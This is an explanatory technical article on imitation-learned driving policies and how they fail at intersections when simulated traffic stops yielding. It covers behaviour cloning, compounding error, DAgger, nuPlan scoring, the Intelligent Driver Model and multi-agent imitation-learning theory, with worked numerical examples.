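# Imitation-learned driving policies and non-reactive simulated drivers at intersections

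## How driving policies are learned from demonstrations and tested in simulated traffic

An imitation-learned driving policy is a function, fitted to examples of driving, that maps the traffic situation around a vehicle to that vehicle's next action or planned path. Benchmark papers usually call it a planner. The vehicle it controls is called the ego vehicle. Developers test such policies in simulation because simulated crashes cost little and harm nobody, but the simulation must also supply the rest of the traffic. The other drivers may respond to the ego vehicle, as people mostly do, or follow a fixed course whatever the ego vehicle does.

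A policy may be tested among drivers that behave differently from those in its training data. This traffic mismatch can run in either direction. A policy trained on demonstrations in which other cars give way may be tested among cars that never do, and a policy trained on recordings of real traffic may be tested among simulated cars that brake by formula. The mismatch shows clearly at intersections, where two paths cross and one driver has to let the other go first.

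### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats driving as a regression problem. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026), the input is commonly sensor data or a bird's-eye view of the scene together with the vehicle's own state, and the output is either control commands (steering, throttle, brake) or a list of waypoints to drive through.

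For two cars it helps to split the input in two, as Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, do. Let $x$ be the state of the ego vehicle (in the simplest case its position), $y$ the state of the other driver's car, and $u$ the action that the demonstrator took. Training then looks for policy weights $\theta$ that minimise the squared error over all $N$ recorded examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i, y_i) - u_i \rVert^2$$

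If the demonstrator drove at 8 m/s in some situation and the policy outputs 7.5 m/s in the same direction, that example adds 0.25 to the loss. The loss has no term for what happens after the action or for situations the demonstrator never encountered. The other driver affects the loss only through the values of $y$ that occurred in the demonstrations. If that driver always slowed down when the two cars came close, the dataset has no example of what to do when he doesn't.

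### Covariate shift and the quadratic bound

Once the policy drives, its own actions determine what it observes next. If it brakes slightly late, the car might be half a metre further forward than the demonstrator ever was at that moment. The training data contains fewer examples close to this situation, so the policy's next action is likely to be worse than its last. The difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives is called covariate shift. The growth of small errors through this loop is called compounding error.

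The classical result on how bad this can get is a theorem of Ross and Bagnell, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Take a drive of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and a policy that disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. Write $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Then

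$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Roughly, one factor of $T$ is the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can spoil. At ten decisions a second for ten seconds, $T$ is 100. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost would be $T\epsilon = 0.1$ if every mistake stayed isolated, but the bound allows $T^2\epsilon = 10$. This is a worst case, though some problems come near it. A sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same $T$ and $\epsilon$.

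The quadratic bound is now mostly of historical interest for driving, because it counts actions as right or wrong, whereas steering and acceleration vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that compounding error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, compared with at most polynomially for discrete actions. This can happen even when the system being controlled looks benign and both the expert and the learned policy are simple. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns without interacting with it can avoid the exponential growth. The paper also shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids compounding error altogether when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out over the possible situations.

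An earlier remedy is to collect data where the learner goes wrong. Ross and colleagues' DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. That policy drives, sometimes with the expert making some of the decisions in the early rounds. The expert then labels each situation that came up with the action he would have taken, and these labelled situations join the dataset. A new policy trains on the whole dataset and drives in the next round. After a number of rounds, the procedure keeps the policy that does best in validation.

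With enough rounds, DAgger reduces the extra cost to about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is measured in the situations that the successive learners reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. In the example above, a $u$ of 3 would give an extra cost of 0.3 plus the constant, instead of 10. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically with $T$.

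At an intersection, a policy can recover from some errors, such as braking a little late on the approach, but may not recover from others, such as rolling in front of a car that will not stop. DAgger is also limited when traffic differs from that in training, because the expert labels only situations that arise during training. If the cars in the training simulator always yield, DAgger collects no labels for situations where cars don't.

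### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the simulator plays back a recorded drive. At each moment the policy outputs the path it would take, and a program measures how far this is from the path the human took. The ego vehicle then continues along the recorded path, whatever the policy's output. The policy's mistakes therefore never affect its later observations, so compounding error cannot appear. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle moves where the policy sends it, and the next observation depends on where it ends up.

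Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners in opposite order. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed this on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. A small neural network given only the centreline of the route and the ego vehicle's recent motion scored 86 out of 100 in open loop and 50 in closed loop among replayed traffic. A simple rule-based driver scored 38 in open loop and 76 in closed loop. In one of the paper's examples, the rule-based driver picked a different lane from the human, which ruined its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. The network predicted the human's lane well, but in simulation its errors built up until the car left the road.

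In a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change its own next position, but other road users respond to those actions only if the simulator's builder designs them to.

### What a simulated driver's motion depends on

In the notation of Mehta and colleagues, the ego vehicle moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where the dot means rate of change. For the other driver there are two possibilities:

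$$\dot{y} = g(x, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \dot{y} = g(y)$$

A simulated driver is reactive if moving the ego vehicle, with everything else unchanged, can change the driver's motion, and non-reactive otherwise. The common types of simulated driver fall into these two categories as follows.

| Simulated driver | What sets the motion | Influence of the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The recorded position at that time | None |
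| Constant speed | The car's own speed and heading | None |
| Self-centred driver | The driver's own state | None |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Own speed, gap to the car ahead, closing speed | Only while the ego vehicle counts as the car ahead |
| Model learned from recordings | Whatever inputs the model receives | Varies with the inputs and with how often the model runs |

Log replay moves each surrounding vehicle along its recorded path. Strictly, the motion is then a function of time rather than of $y$, but the important point is that it doesn't depend on $x$. The paths are realistic because people drove them, but they include those people's reactions to the car that made the recording. A replayed driver who stopped for that car will stop at the same spot even if the ego vehicle is still fifty metres away, and one who went ahead because the recording car waited will go ahead even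 if the ego vehicle doesn't wait. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Towards learning-based planning*, the paper that describes nuPlan, that a replayed scene quickly becomes implausible once the planner departs from the log.

The crudest driver model assumes constant speed, and it is used in planners as well as in simulated traffic. Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a planner that forecasts every other road user by assuming it will keep its current velocity for eight seconds. The planner therefore treats other road users as non-reactive even when the simulator makes them reactive. The self-centred driver in Mehta and colleagues' experiments is slightly more sophisticated because it acts on its own state, but it still doesn't take the ego vehicle's position as an input.

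Widely used simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically fill their roads with rule-based or replayed cars, which Rahmani and colleagues regard as a main weakness of current practice. The alternative is to use driver models learned from recordings. A learned model can respond to other cars if it is rerun at every step, but it is non-reactive if it produces a whole trajectory from the first observation and then follows it. Learned models are also prone to the compounding errors described above. When Karnchanachari and colleagues tried to use motion-forecasting networks as traffic, the networks predicted each car separately, and some of the predicted paths collided.

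### The Intelligent Driver Model

The rule-based driver in most of this work is IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented it as a new model and used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It is a single-lane model. Its one output is the car's acceleration:

$$\dot{v} = a\,(1 - F - G), \qquad F = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad G = (s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT_h + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

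The speed term $F$ holds the car back as it nears its driver's preferred speed, and the gap term $G$ does so as it closes on the car ahead. Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would like, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the rate at which that gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a standstill distance $s_0$, a following time $T_h$ multiplied by the speed, and an extra allowance for closing in on the leader. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate, and $\delta$ governs how the acceleration tails off near $v_0$. (The usual symbol for the following time is $T$, which here already stands for the number of steps.)

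This example uses four values from Treiber and colleagues, $a = 0.73$ m/s², $b = 1.67$ m/s², $T_h = 1.6$ s and $\delta = 4$, and assumes a standstill distance of 2 m and a desired speed of 15 m/s to suit a town. A car travels at 10 m/s, 20 m behind another doing 6 m/s, so $\Delta v$ is 4 m/s. The desired gap is $2 + 16 + 18.1 = 36.1$ m, much more than the actual 20 m. The speed term is $(10/15)^4 = 0.20$ and the gap term is $(36.1/20)^2 = 3.26$. The acceleration is therefore $0.73 \times (1 - 0.20 - 3.26)$, or about −1.8 m/s², which is firm braking. Without the car ahead, the gap term would be zero and the car would accelerate at 0.59 m/s².

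When the only other car is approaching from a side street, the basic Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives the same acceleration as on an empty road. Its formula uses the gap $s$ to the car ahead in the same lane and doesn't include cars about to cross. An IDM driver can therefore follow a queue impeccably and still accelerate towards a crossing vehicle.

Simulator builders have partly addressed this. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues widen each simulated car's planned path into a strip and treat the nearest object that is on the strip, or might move onto it, as the car ahead. They also describe stretching other objects' outlines in proportion to their speed so that a merging car is included sooner. An ego vehicle that crosses the path can then make the simulated car brake, but only once the simulator selects it as the car ahead, and the simulated car responds as it would to any obstacle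 in its lane. The model does not represent right of way or any guess about who intends to go first. At an intersection, "reactive" cars may therefore react less than the label suggests, since $\dot{y}$ depends on $x$ in some configurations but not in others.

### Two cars and one conflict zone

The basic test case is a pair of cars on crossing paths. In Mehta and colleagues' version, the autonomous car starts on the left of the intersection and the human-driven car starts at the bottom. The autonomous car must reach a goal on the opposite side while keeping a safe distance. The patch of road that both paths cover is the conflict zone, and the cars must not occupy it at the same time.

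In a hypothetical but ordinary case, two cars, each 5 m long, approach a 5 m deep conflict zone at 10 m/s. The front of the ego vehicle is 20 m from the zone, so it will occupy the zone between 2.0 and 3.0 seconds from now. The front of the other car is 25 m away, so it will occupy the zone between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds from now. If neither driver reacts, both cars will be in the zone for half a second.

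A reactive driver can easily avoid the collision by slowing to an average of 8.3 m/s or less, so that he arrives after the ego vehicle has cleared the zone. If he is non-reactive, the ego vehicle must make the whole adjustment, either by slowing to an average of about 5.7 m/s and passing behind him or by averaging 12 m/s and clearing the zone first. Holding a steady 10 m/s is the right choice if the driver reacts but leads to a collision if he doesn't, and the two situations may look identical when the policy has to choose.

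### nuPlan and its closed-loop score

Most of the larger tests use nuPlan, which Karnchanachari and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each closed-loop scenario starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. The non-reactive version replays the recorded movements of all other road users. The reactive version controls the other vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) but still replays pedestrians and cyclists. Three of the 14 scenario types in the nuPlan challenge start with the ego vehicle crossing or turning at an intersection.

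The closed-loop score is computed the same way in both versions. It starts as a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress relative to the human driver (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A planner that covers 80% of the human's distance and comes too close to another car, but is otherwise faultless, gets $(0 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16$, or 62.5 on the 0 to 100 scale that most papers use. This average is then multiplied by penalties. The scenario scores zero if the planner has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 m into oncoming traffic or makes too little progress. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score.

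Under these rules, the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a stopped road user or one in front of it, or if it collides with a car in the next lane during a lane change. It is not at fault if it is struck from behind or while standing still. The ego vehicle therefore receives no collision penalty when it drives cautiously and a replayed car runs into the back of it, although a human driver in that car would probably have braked.

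## How a change in the other driver becomes an error in the learned policy

At an intersection, a mistake by the ego vehicle changes what the other driver sees, and that driver's response changes what the ego vehicle sees next. Covariate shift therefore involves both cars. Mehta and colleagues describe it with two linear equations. A little more algebra on the same equations shows what happens when the other driver stops responding.

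### The coupled errors of two cars

Take a demonstrated situation $(x, y)$ and a nearby situation $(x', y')$ that comes up while the policy is driving. The ego error $e_x = x' - x$ measures how far the ego vehicle is from where the demonstrator had it. The other-driver error $e_y = y' - y$ does the same for the other car. If the policy reproduces the demonstrator's action at $(x, y)$, and the other driver follows the same rule $g$ in training and in the test, the errors change at these rates:

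$$\dot e_x = f(x', \pi(x', y')) - f(x, \pi(x, y)), \qquad \dot e_y = g(x', y') - g(x, y)$$

For small errors, each difference is roughly a slope multiplied by an error. Writing $\nabla_x$ for the slope with respect to $x$, and likewise for the other variables, gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} \dot e_x \\ \dot e_y \end{bmatrix} = A \begin{bmatrix} e_x \\ e_y \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} \nabla_x f + \nabla_u f\, \nabla_x \pi & \nabla_u f\, \nabla_y \pi \\ \nabla_x g & \nabla_y g \end{bmatrix}$$

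In the general version, $g$ may also depend on the ego vehicle's action $u$, which adds a term to each lower block, but the driver at the intersection doesn't use $u$. The ego vehicle's action in this experiment is its velocity, so the upper blocks reduce to $\nabla_x \pi$ and $\nabla_y \pi$.

If each car's position is its distance along its own lane, each of the four blocks is a single number, in metres per second of speed per metre of error. The values below are invented for a case where the demonstrator's car goes first and the other driver gives way.

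| Block | What it measures | Example value (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left, $a$ | Effect of the ego error on the ego vehicle's speed | +0.2 |
| Upper right, $b$ | Effect of the other-driver error on the ego vehicle's speed | −0.5 |
| Lower left, $c$ | Effect of the ego error on the other car's speed | +0.5 |
| Lower right, $d$ | Effect of the other-driver error on the other car's speed | −1 |

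The upper-left block is the ego vehicle's feedback on its own error. Its value is positive here, so an ego vehicle that is 1 m late drives 0.2 m/s slower and falls further behind, whereas a negative value would bring it back towards the demonstration. The upper-right block is the policy's sensitivity to the other car. This policy slows by 0.5 m/s for every metre that the other car is ahead of its demonstrated position. The lower-left block is the other driver's reaction to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle is 1 m late, he drives 0.5 m/s slower and leaves it room. The lower-right block is his feedback on his own error, which steadily returns him to his demonstrated position.

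Small errors die out if all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts. In the example, the eigenvalues are about −0.07 and −0.73, so the two cars slowly return to the demonstrated behaviour even though the ego vehicle's feedback has the wrong sign. The other driver's patience makes up for this flaw in the policy, so a developer who tested only with this driver might never notice it.

### When the other driver stops responding

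Mehta and colleagues test policies with a driver who ignores the ego vehicle, but they don't use these equations to work out the effect of his behaviour. The next two steps are derived from their equations but do not appear in their paper. Here $h(y)$ denotes the non-reactive driver's velocity, as distinct from $g(x, y)$, the rule followed by the driver in the demonstrations.

First, $h$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the lower-left block is zero. The other driver no longer responds to the ego vehicle's errors, and the ego vehicle must do all the avoiding. The eigenvalues are therefore the two diagonal entries, +0.2 and −1 in the example, and an ego error that used to die out now grows by about a fifth every second. If the other car holds a constant speed, its diagonal entry is zero too, so it never corrects errors in its position.

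Second, the other-driver error now compares two different rules. Adding and subtracting $h(y)$ separates the effect of the error from the effect of the new driver:

$$\dot e_y = h(y') - g(x, y) \approx \nabla_y h \, e_y + r(x, y), \qquad r(x, y) = h(y) - g(x, y)$$

The forcing term $r$ is the difference between what the new driver and the old one would do in the same demonstrated situation, and it doesn't shrink when the errors do. Suppose both cars start precisely where they started in a demonstration and the policy copies the demonstrator perfectly. If the new driver would travel 2 m/s faster at that point, the error between the cars' demonstrated and actual positions still starts growing at 2 m/s, so zero error is no longer an equilibrium.

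This second change seems more important than the first because the eigenvalue test cannot detect it. The test uses only slopes, but a forcing term can push a system away from the demonstrations even when its matrix is stable. If the forcing is constant and both diagonal entries are negative, the errors settle at a nonzero value. If the other car holds its speed whatever happens, the other-driver error can keep growing.

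The forcing term is zero in any demonstration where the other driver had no reason to adjust, such as when the ego vehicle was far away. It is largest where the other driver braked hard to let the ego vehicle through. A change in the other driver's behavior can therefore have no effect on most of a drive but cause serious errors for a few seconds at a junction.

The same algebra applies to a policy trained among replayed cars and tested among responsive ones. In that case, $r$ changes sign and a lower-left block appears. Whether this new coupling helps depends on how the responsive drivers react.

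### A driver who holds his speed instead of braking

Suppose that in the demonstrations the other driver approaches at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², while the test driver holds 10 m/s. After $t$ seconds, the forcing term is $2t$ m/s and the test car is $t^2$ metres ahead of the demonstrated car's position, which is 4 m after 2 seconds and 9 m after 3 seconds. This calculation does not depend on the learned policy, so the gap appears even if the policy makes no errors on the recorded examples.

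What the policy does about the discrepancy depends on the upper row of $A$. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the discrepancy at 4 m and let the policy slow by 0.5 m/s for each metre, so that the ego vehicle starts to lose ground at 2 m/s. If its feedback is −1 per second, its lag behind the demonstration is

$$2\,(1 - e^{-t})$$

metres, which is 1.9 m after 3 seconds and never exceeds 2 m. If its feedback is +0.2 per second, the lag is

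$$10\,(e^{0.2t} - 1)$$

metres, which is 8.2 m after 3 seconds and still growing. Both policies faced the same driver and had the same sensitivity to him, so the difference comes entirely from how each responds to being late.

Mehta and colleagues derive a general limit on the ego error under the assumption that the other-driver error never exceeds some value $E$. For a single lane it reads

$$|e_x(t)| \le \frac{|b|\,E}{|a|}\left(e^{|a|t} - 1\right)$$

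For the unstable policy, the formula gives 8.2 m after 3 seconds, which is exact. For the stable policy, it gives 38 m instead of the true 1.9 m, because it uses the size of $a$ and discards its sign. (An earlier line of their derivation keeps the sign and gives the right answer.) The assumption about $E$ is a bigger problem for non-reactive traffic. With the test driver above, the discrepancy reaches 25 m after 5 seconds, when the demonstrated car stops, and then grows by 10 m every second. As a result, even the stable policy is 8.5 m behind the demonstration at 5 seconds and falling further back.

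A small ego error can still be unsafe. In the earlier intersection example, both cars approach the conflict zone at 10 m/s, with the ego vehicle 20 m away and the other car 25 m away. In the demonstration, the other driver brakes at 2 m/s² and stops after exactly 25 m, at the edge of the zone, while the ego vehicle clears it after 3 seconds. The test driver doesn't brake and occupies the zone from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. To pass behind him, the ego vehicle would have to be 15 m behind its demonstrated position at 3.5 seconds. With the growing discrepancy, it is only about 3.6 m behind at that moment under the stable policy and about 8.6 m behind under the unstable one. Under both policies, it has already been in the zone at the same time as the other car.

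"Error" in these equations means departure from the demonstration, which is sometimes the right response. The stable policy fails here because it stays close to a demonstration that relied on the other driver braking. If the dataset also contains demonstrations in which the ego vehicle waited, as it probably does when the starting positions vary, a policy may move towards those instead. The linear equations cannot predict whether it will, because they hold only near one demonstration.

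Training may also give the ego vehicle's feedback the wrong sign. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves its exponential lower bound by constructing two systems, each with an expert whose corrections stabilise that system and destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but would fail to imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, the errors of plain behaviour cloning accumulated. Random actions, and no action at all, produced larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. The construction is artificial and contains no second driver. Still, the other driver's forcing term pushes the ego vehicle off the demonstrated path, and demonstrations that hardly leave that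 path contain very little information about how to return to it.

### Trained among replayed cars, tested among copies of itself

The reverse mismatch appeared early in work on simulated highway drivers. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) aimed to learn models of human drivers that could populate a simulated road. They started with GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), which trains a second network, the critic, to distinguish recorded driving from the policy's driving, and trains the policy to get a high score from the critic. Unlike behaviour cloning, GAIL lets the policy drive during training, so the training includes situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. This deals with ordinary covariate shift as long as the training and test environments are the same.

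In single-vehicle training, the policy controls one car, and every other car repeats its recorded path from US Highway 101 or Interstate 80. When the finished policy controls many cars at once, the cars around each one now react to it and make mistakes of their own instead of following recorded paths. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that small errors by one vehicle could destabilise the vehicles around it until many of them failed.

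In the notation above, the lower-left block was zero during training but is not zero in the test. This new coupling can make errors grow. Suppose two cars each have a feedback of −0.2 per second, so either would recover on its own, and each picks up the other's error at a rate of 0.5 per second ($b = c = 0.5$). The eigenvalues are then −0.7 and +0.3, and an error that the two cars share grows. Reactive drivers who reproduce each other's deviations can therefore destabilise two sound policies, even though a reactive driver who gives way can stabilise a flawed one, as in the first example.

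Bhattacharyya and colleagues' remedy, PS-GAIL (parameter-sharing GAIL), trains one policy while it controls many cars. Training starts with a few controlled cars and adds 10 every 200 iterations until there are 100. The researchers tested PS-GAIL and single-vehicle policies in 10,000 simulated episodes, each with 100 controlled cars and lasting up to 20 seconds. PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded human driving, especially towards the end of the episodes, and produced fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road. The researchers also varied the number of controlled cars and replayed the rest from the recordings. As the number of controlled cars rose, the single-vehicle policy deteriorated rapidly, and PS-GAIL much more slowly.

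The last test is the most informative because it shows performance falling as policy-driven cars replace replayed ones. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of reactivity. Unlike the replayed cars, the policy-driven ones respond to their neighbours, but they also drive less well than people. A policy might cope with competent responsive drivers and still fail among a hundred imperfect copies of itself. The data also come from highways, where cars mostly follow one another and rarely have to decide who crosses first.

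### Cues that work only in the demonstrations

The linear equations describe how errors spread but not why a policy would respond badly to being late. The policy may rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on camera images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. An identical network with the dashboard masked out has to rely on the pedestrian as its cue, and drives well.

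De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. The cloned policy fails because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Past actions are a common source of this error. A driver who braked a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly in recorded data. To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in several standard control tasks and video games. The policies still predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but scored lower.

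They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues for simulated driving in the video game GTA-V, with and without the ego vehicle's past positions as an input:

| Inputs | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

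The policy with history predicted the human better but drove worse by every measure. The spreads are wide, particularly for collisions, so the comparison is only suggestive. De Haan and colleagues cite other driving studies with the same pattern.

A driver who always gives way creates a similar problem at an intersection. If the other car slows every time the demonstrator keeps going, a policy can fit the data with the rule "if moving, keep moving" and never use the other car's speed. The rule works in every demonstration because the other driver always yields. Once the other driver stops yielding, the cue stays the same even though the correct action has changed. The same problem can also produce positive feedback, where a policy that brakes because it was braking a moment ago becomes increasingly delayed. No experiment in the papers above tests this explanation for yielding drivers, but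 it seems a likely consequence of the same mechanism.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network on random subsets of its inputs, so that it contains a separate policy for each guess about which inputs the expert used. They then choose among the guesses, either by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree most or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. At an intersection, the second method would presumably need some simulated drivers who don't yield, because otherwise the bad rule would earn as much reward as the good one.

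Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept the failures that de Haan and colleagues report but dispute that causal confounding explains them. Confounding, in the strict sense, requires a hidden variable that affects both the situation and the expert's action, and in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the learner can observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited data covering every situation, behaviour cloning would therefore learn the right policy, with or without the brake light among its inputs. Spencer and colleagues blame limited data, or a policy class that cannot represent the expert, combined with feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs. They agree that such a hidden variable would cause errors even with unlimited data.

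Real intersections might well have hidden causes. For example, a human demonstrator may go first because the other driver waved, but the dataset may record only positions and speeds. Still, the two accounts have much the same practical consequence for drivers who never yield. Spencer and colleagues' reassurance depends on data that cover every situation, and demonstrations with a driver who always gives way include none where the other driver doesn't yield.

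### Three regimes of difficulty

How much error that gap in the data causes depends on the problem. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, based on whether the policy class can represent the expert exactly and how much more often the learner visits any situation than the demonstrator did. They write $C$ for the largest ratio between the two visit frequencies. If a learner spends 1% of its time in near misses and the demonstrator spent 0.1%, the ratio for near misses is 10.

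In the easy regime, the policy class can represent the expert. With enough data, the learner copies the expert exactly, so it visits the same situations and has no compounding error. Spencer and colleagues found that several popular imitation-learning benchmarks fall into this regime, where plain behaviour cloning does very well, and argued that one can therefore learn little from them about compounding error in practice.

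In the "Goldilocks" regime, the policy class cannot represent the expert, so some error $\epsilon$ always remains, but the demonstrator visited every situation at least occasionally and $C$ is finite. Behaviour cloning then has an extra cost of at most

$$\min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

where $u$ is the same quantity as in DAgger's bound. With the earlier values $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 3$, this is $0.3C$, up to a ceiling of 10. A ratio of 10 gives an extra cost of 3, and beyond a ratio of about 33 the quadratic bound takes over. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE for this regime. ALICE runs the learner in a simulator to find out which situations it reaches, and then gives the matching demonstrations more weight in training. Under varying assumptions this brings the cost down to the order of $T\epsilon$ without any further questions to the expert.

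In the hard regime, the policy class cannot represent the expert, and the expert never visited some situations, so $C$ is infinite. Reweighting the expert's data does not help because the data contains no examples from those situations. In the worst case, only further interaction with the expert, as in DAgger, keeps the error from growing quadratically with the horizon.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems are in the middle regime. That may be right if the traffic stays the same, as their analysis assumes, but a change in the other driver can undo the guarantee even in the easy regime. A learner that copies the expert exactly in every demonstrated situation stays among those situations only if the other driver also behaves as before. Once the forcing term moves that driver elsewhere, zero error on the training distribution no longer guarantees low error on the road. ALICE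 has a related weakness, because it will compute weights for the wrong traffic if its simulator contains only yielding drivers.

A dataset of human driving is unlikely to be this one-sided, because people sometimes fail to give way and recordings include some of those moments. The ratio $C$ may then be finite but very large. This is formally better than the hard regime but often no better in practice, because $0.3C$ often exceeds the ceiling of 10.

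### Why matching the demonstrations cannot reveal what to do when nobody yields

Two human demonstrators might drive identically when the other car gives way, but when it doesn't, one brakes and the other keeps going. If the other car always gives way in the dataset, their recordings are identical, so any learning algorithm must produce the same policy from either. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two demonstrators. When the other car keeps coming, the policy's action depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

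Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, turn a closely related observation into a theorem. Their setting is a mediator who recommends actions to several agents, such as a navigation app that suggests routes to drivers, and who learns from an expert mediator's past recommendations. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be the total reward that agent $i$ can expect if everyone follows the learned recommendations $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert's. The value gap is the most that any agent loses by the change from expert to learner when everyone obeys:

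$$\max_i \left( J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma) \right)$$

Agents may also deviate from their recommendations by ignoring or modifying them. The regret $\mathcal{R}(\sigma)$ is the most that any single agent could gain by doing so while the others follow theirs. The regret gap, $\mathcal{R}(\sigma) - \mathcal{R}(\sigma_E)$, is how much larger this maximum gain is under the learner's $\sigma$ than under $\sigma_E$.

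For one agent $i$ and one deviation $\phi$, the gain from deviating splits into three parts:

$$J_i(\sigma, \phi) - J_i(\sigma) = \underbrace{J_i(\sigma, \phi) - J_i(\sigma_E, \phi)}_{\text{learner vs expert, with deviation}} + \underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E, \phi) - J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain under the expert}} + \underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{learner vs expert, all obey}}$$

Imitation learning can make the last part small, and the middle part is a property of the expert. The first part depends on what the learner recommends in situations that arise only because an agent deviated. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learner matches the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the value gap is zero, yet the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. One agent's deviation leads to a state that the expert's demonstrations never visit, and the learner gives bad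 recommendations there.

A driver who merely ignores the ego vehicle is a simpler case than the one Tang and colleagues study. Their deviating agent pursues its own reward, the learner has to be ready for the most profitable deviation in a whole class, and regret measures the deviator's gain. The non-reactive driver makes one fixed deviation and isn't trying to exploit the policy's weaknesses. The important quantity is the ego vehicle's loss, which is the first part of the split with the ego vehicle's reward in place of the deviator's and the sign reversed. To make that loss small, the learner only needs to know what the expert would do in the situations this driver creates. Demonstrations with drivers who hold their speed could provide that, but they would not make the policy safe against a driver who accelerates to exploit its caution, which is closer to Tang and colleagues' problem.

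Rare examples of non-yielding provide limited help. Tang and colleagues show that if the expert visits every state with a frequency of at least $\beta$, the regret gap of behaviour cloning is at most on the order of $\epsilon u H / \beta$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With the earlier values and a $\beta$ of 0.001, this bound is 300 (ignoring constants), which is more than an agent could gain in a 100-step game with rewards between −1 and 1. Two other algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, remove the factor $1/\beta$. MALICE reweights the demonstrations as ALICE does, but for the worst deviation, while BLADES asks the expert for a recommendation after each possible deviation.

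In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner that knew exactly how the world responds to every action could get around the missing data by steering back to states the expert had visited. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that such knowledge is not always enough. For any algorithm that learns only from fixed recordings, the paper constructs a purely competitive two-player game in which the algorithm remains exploitable even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the dynamics. The experts play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. They therefore have no reason to visit states that only a joint change of strategy would reach, and the learner can go wrong there. Behaviour cloning does work in games where the best responses to the learned policies stay within the states that the experts visited.

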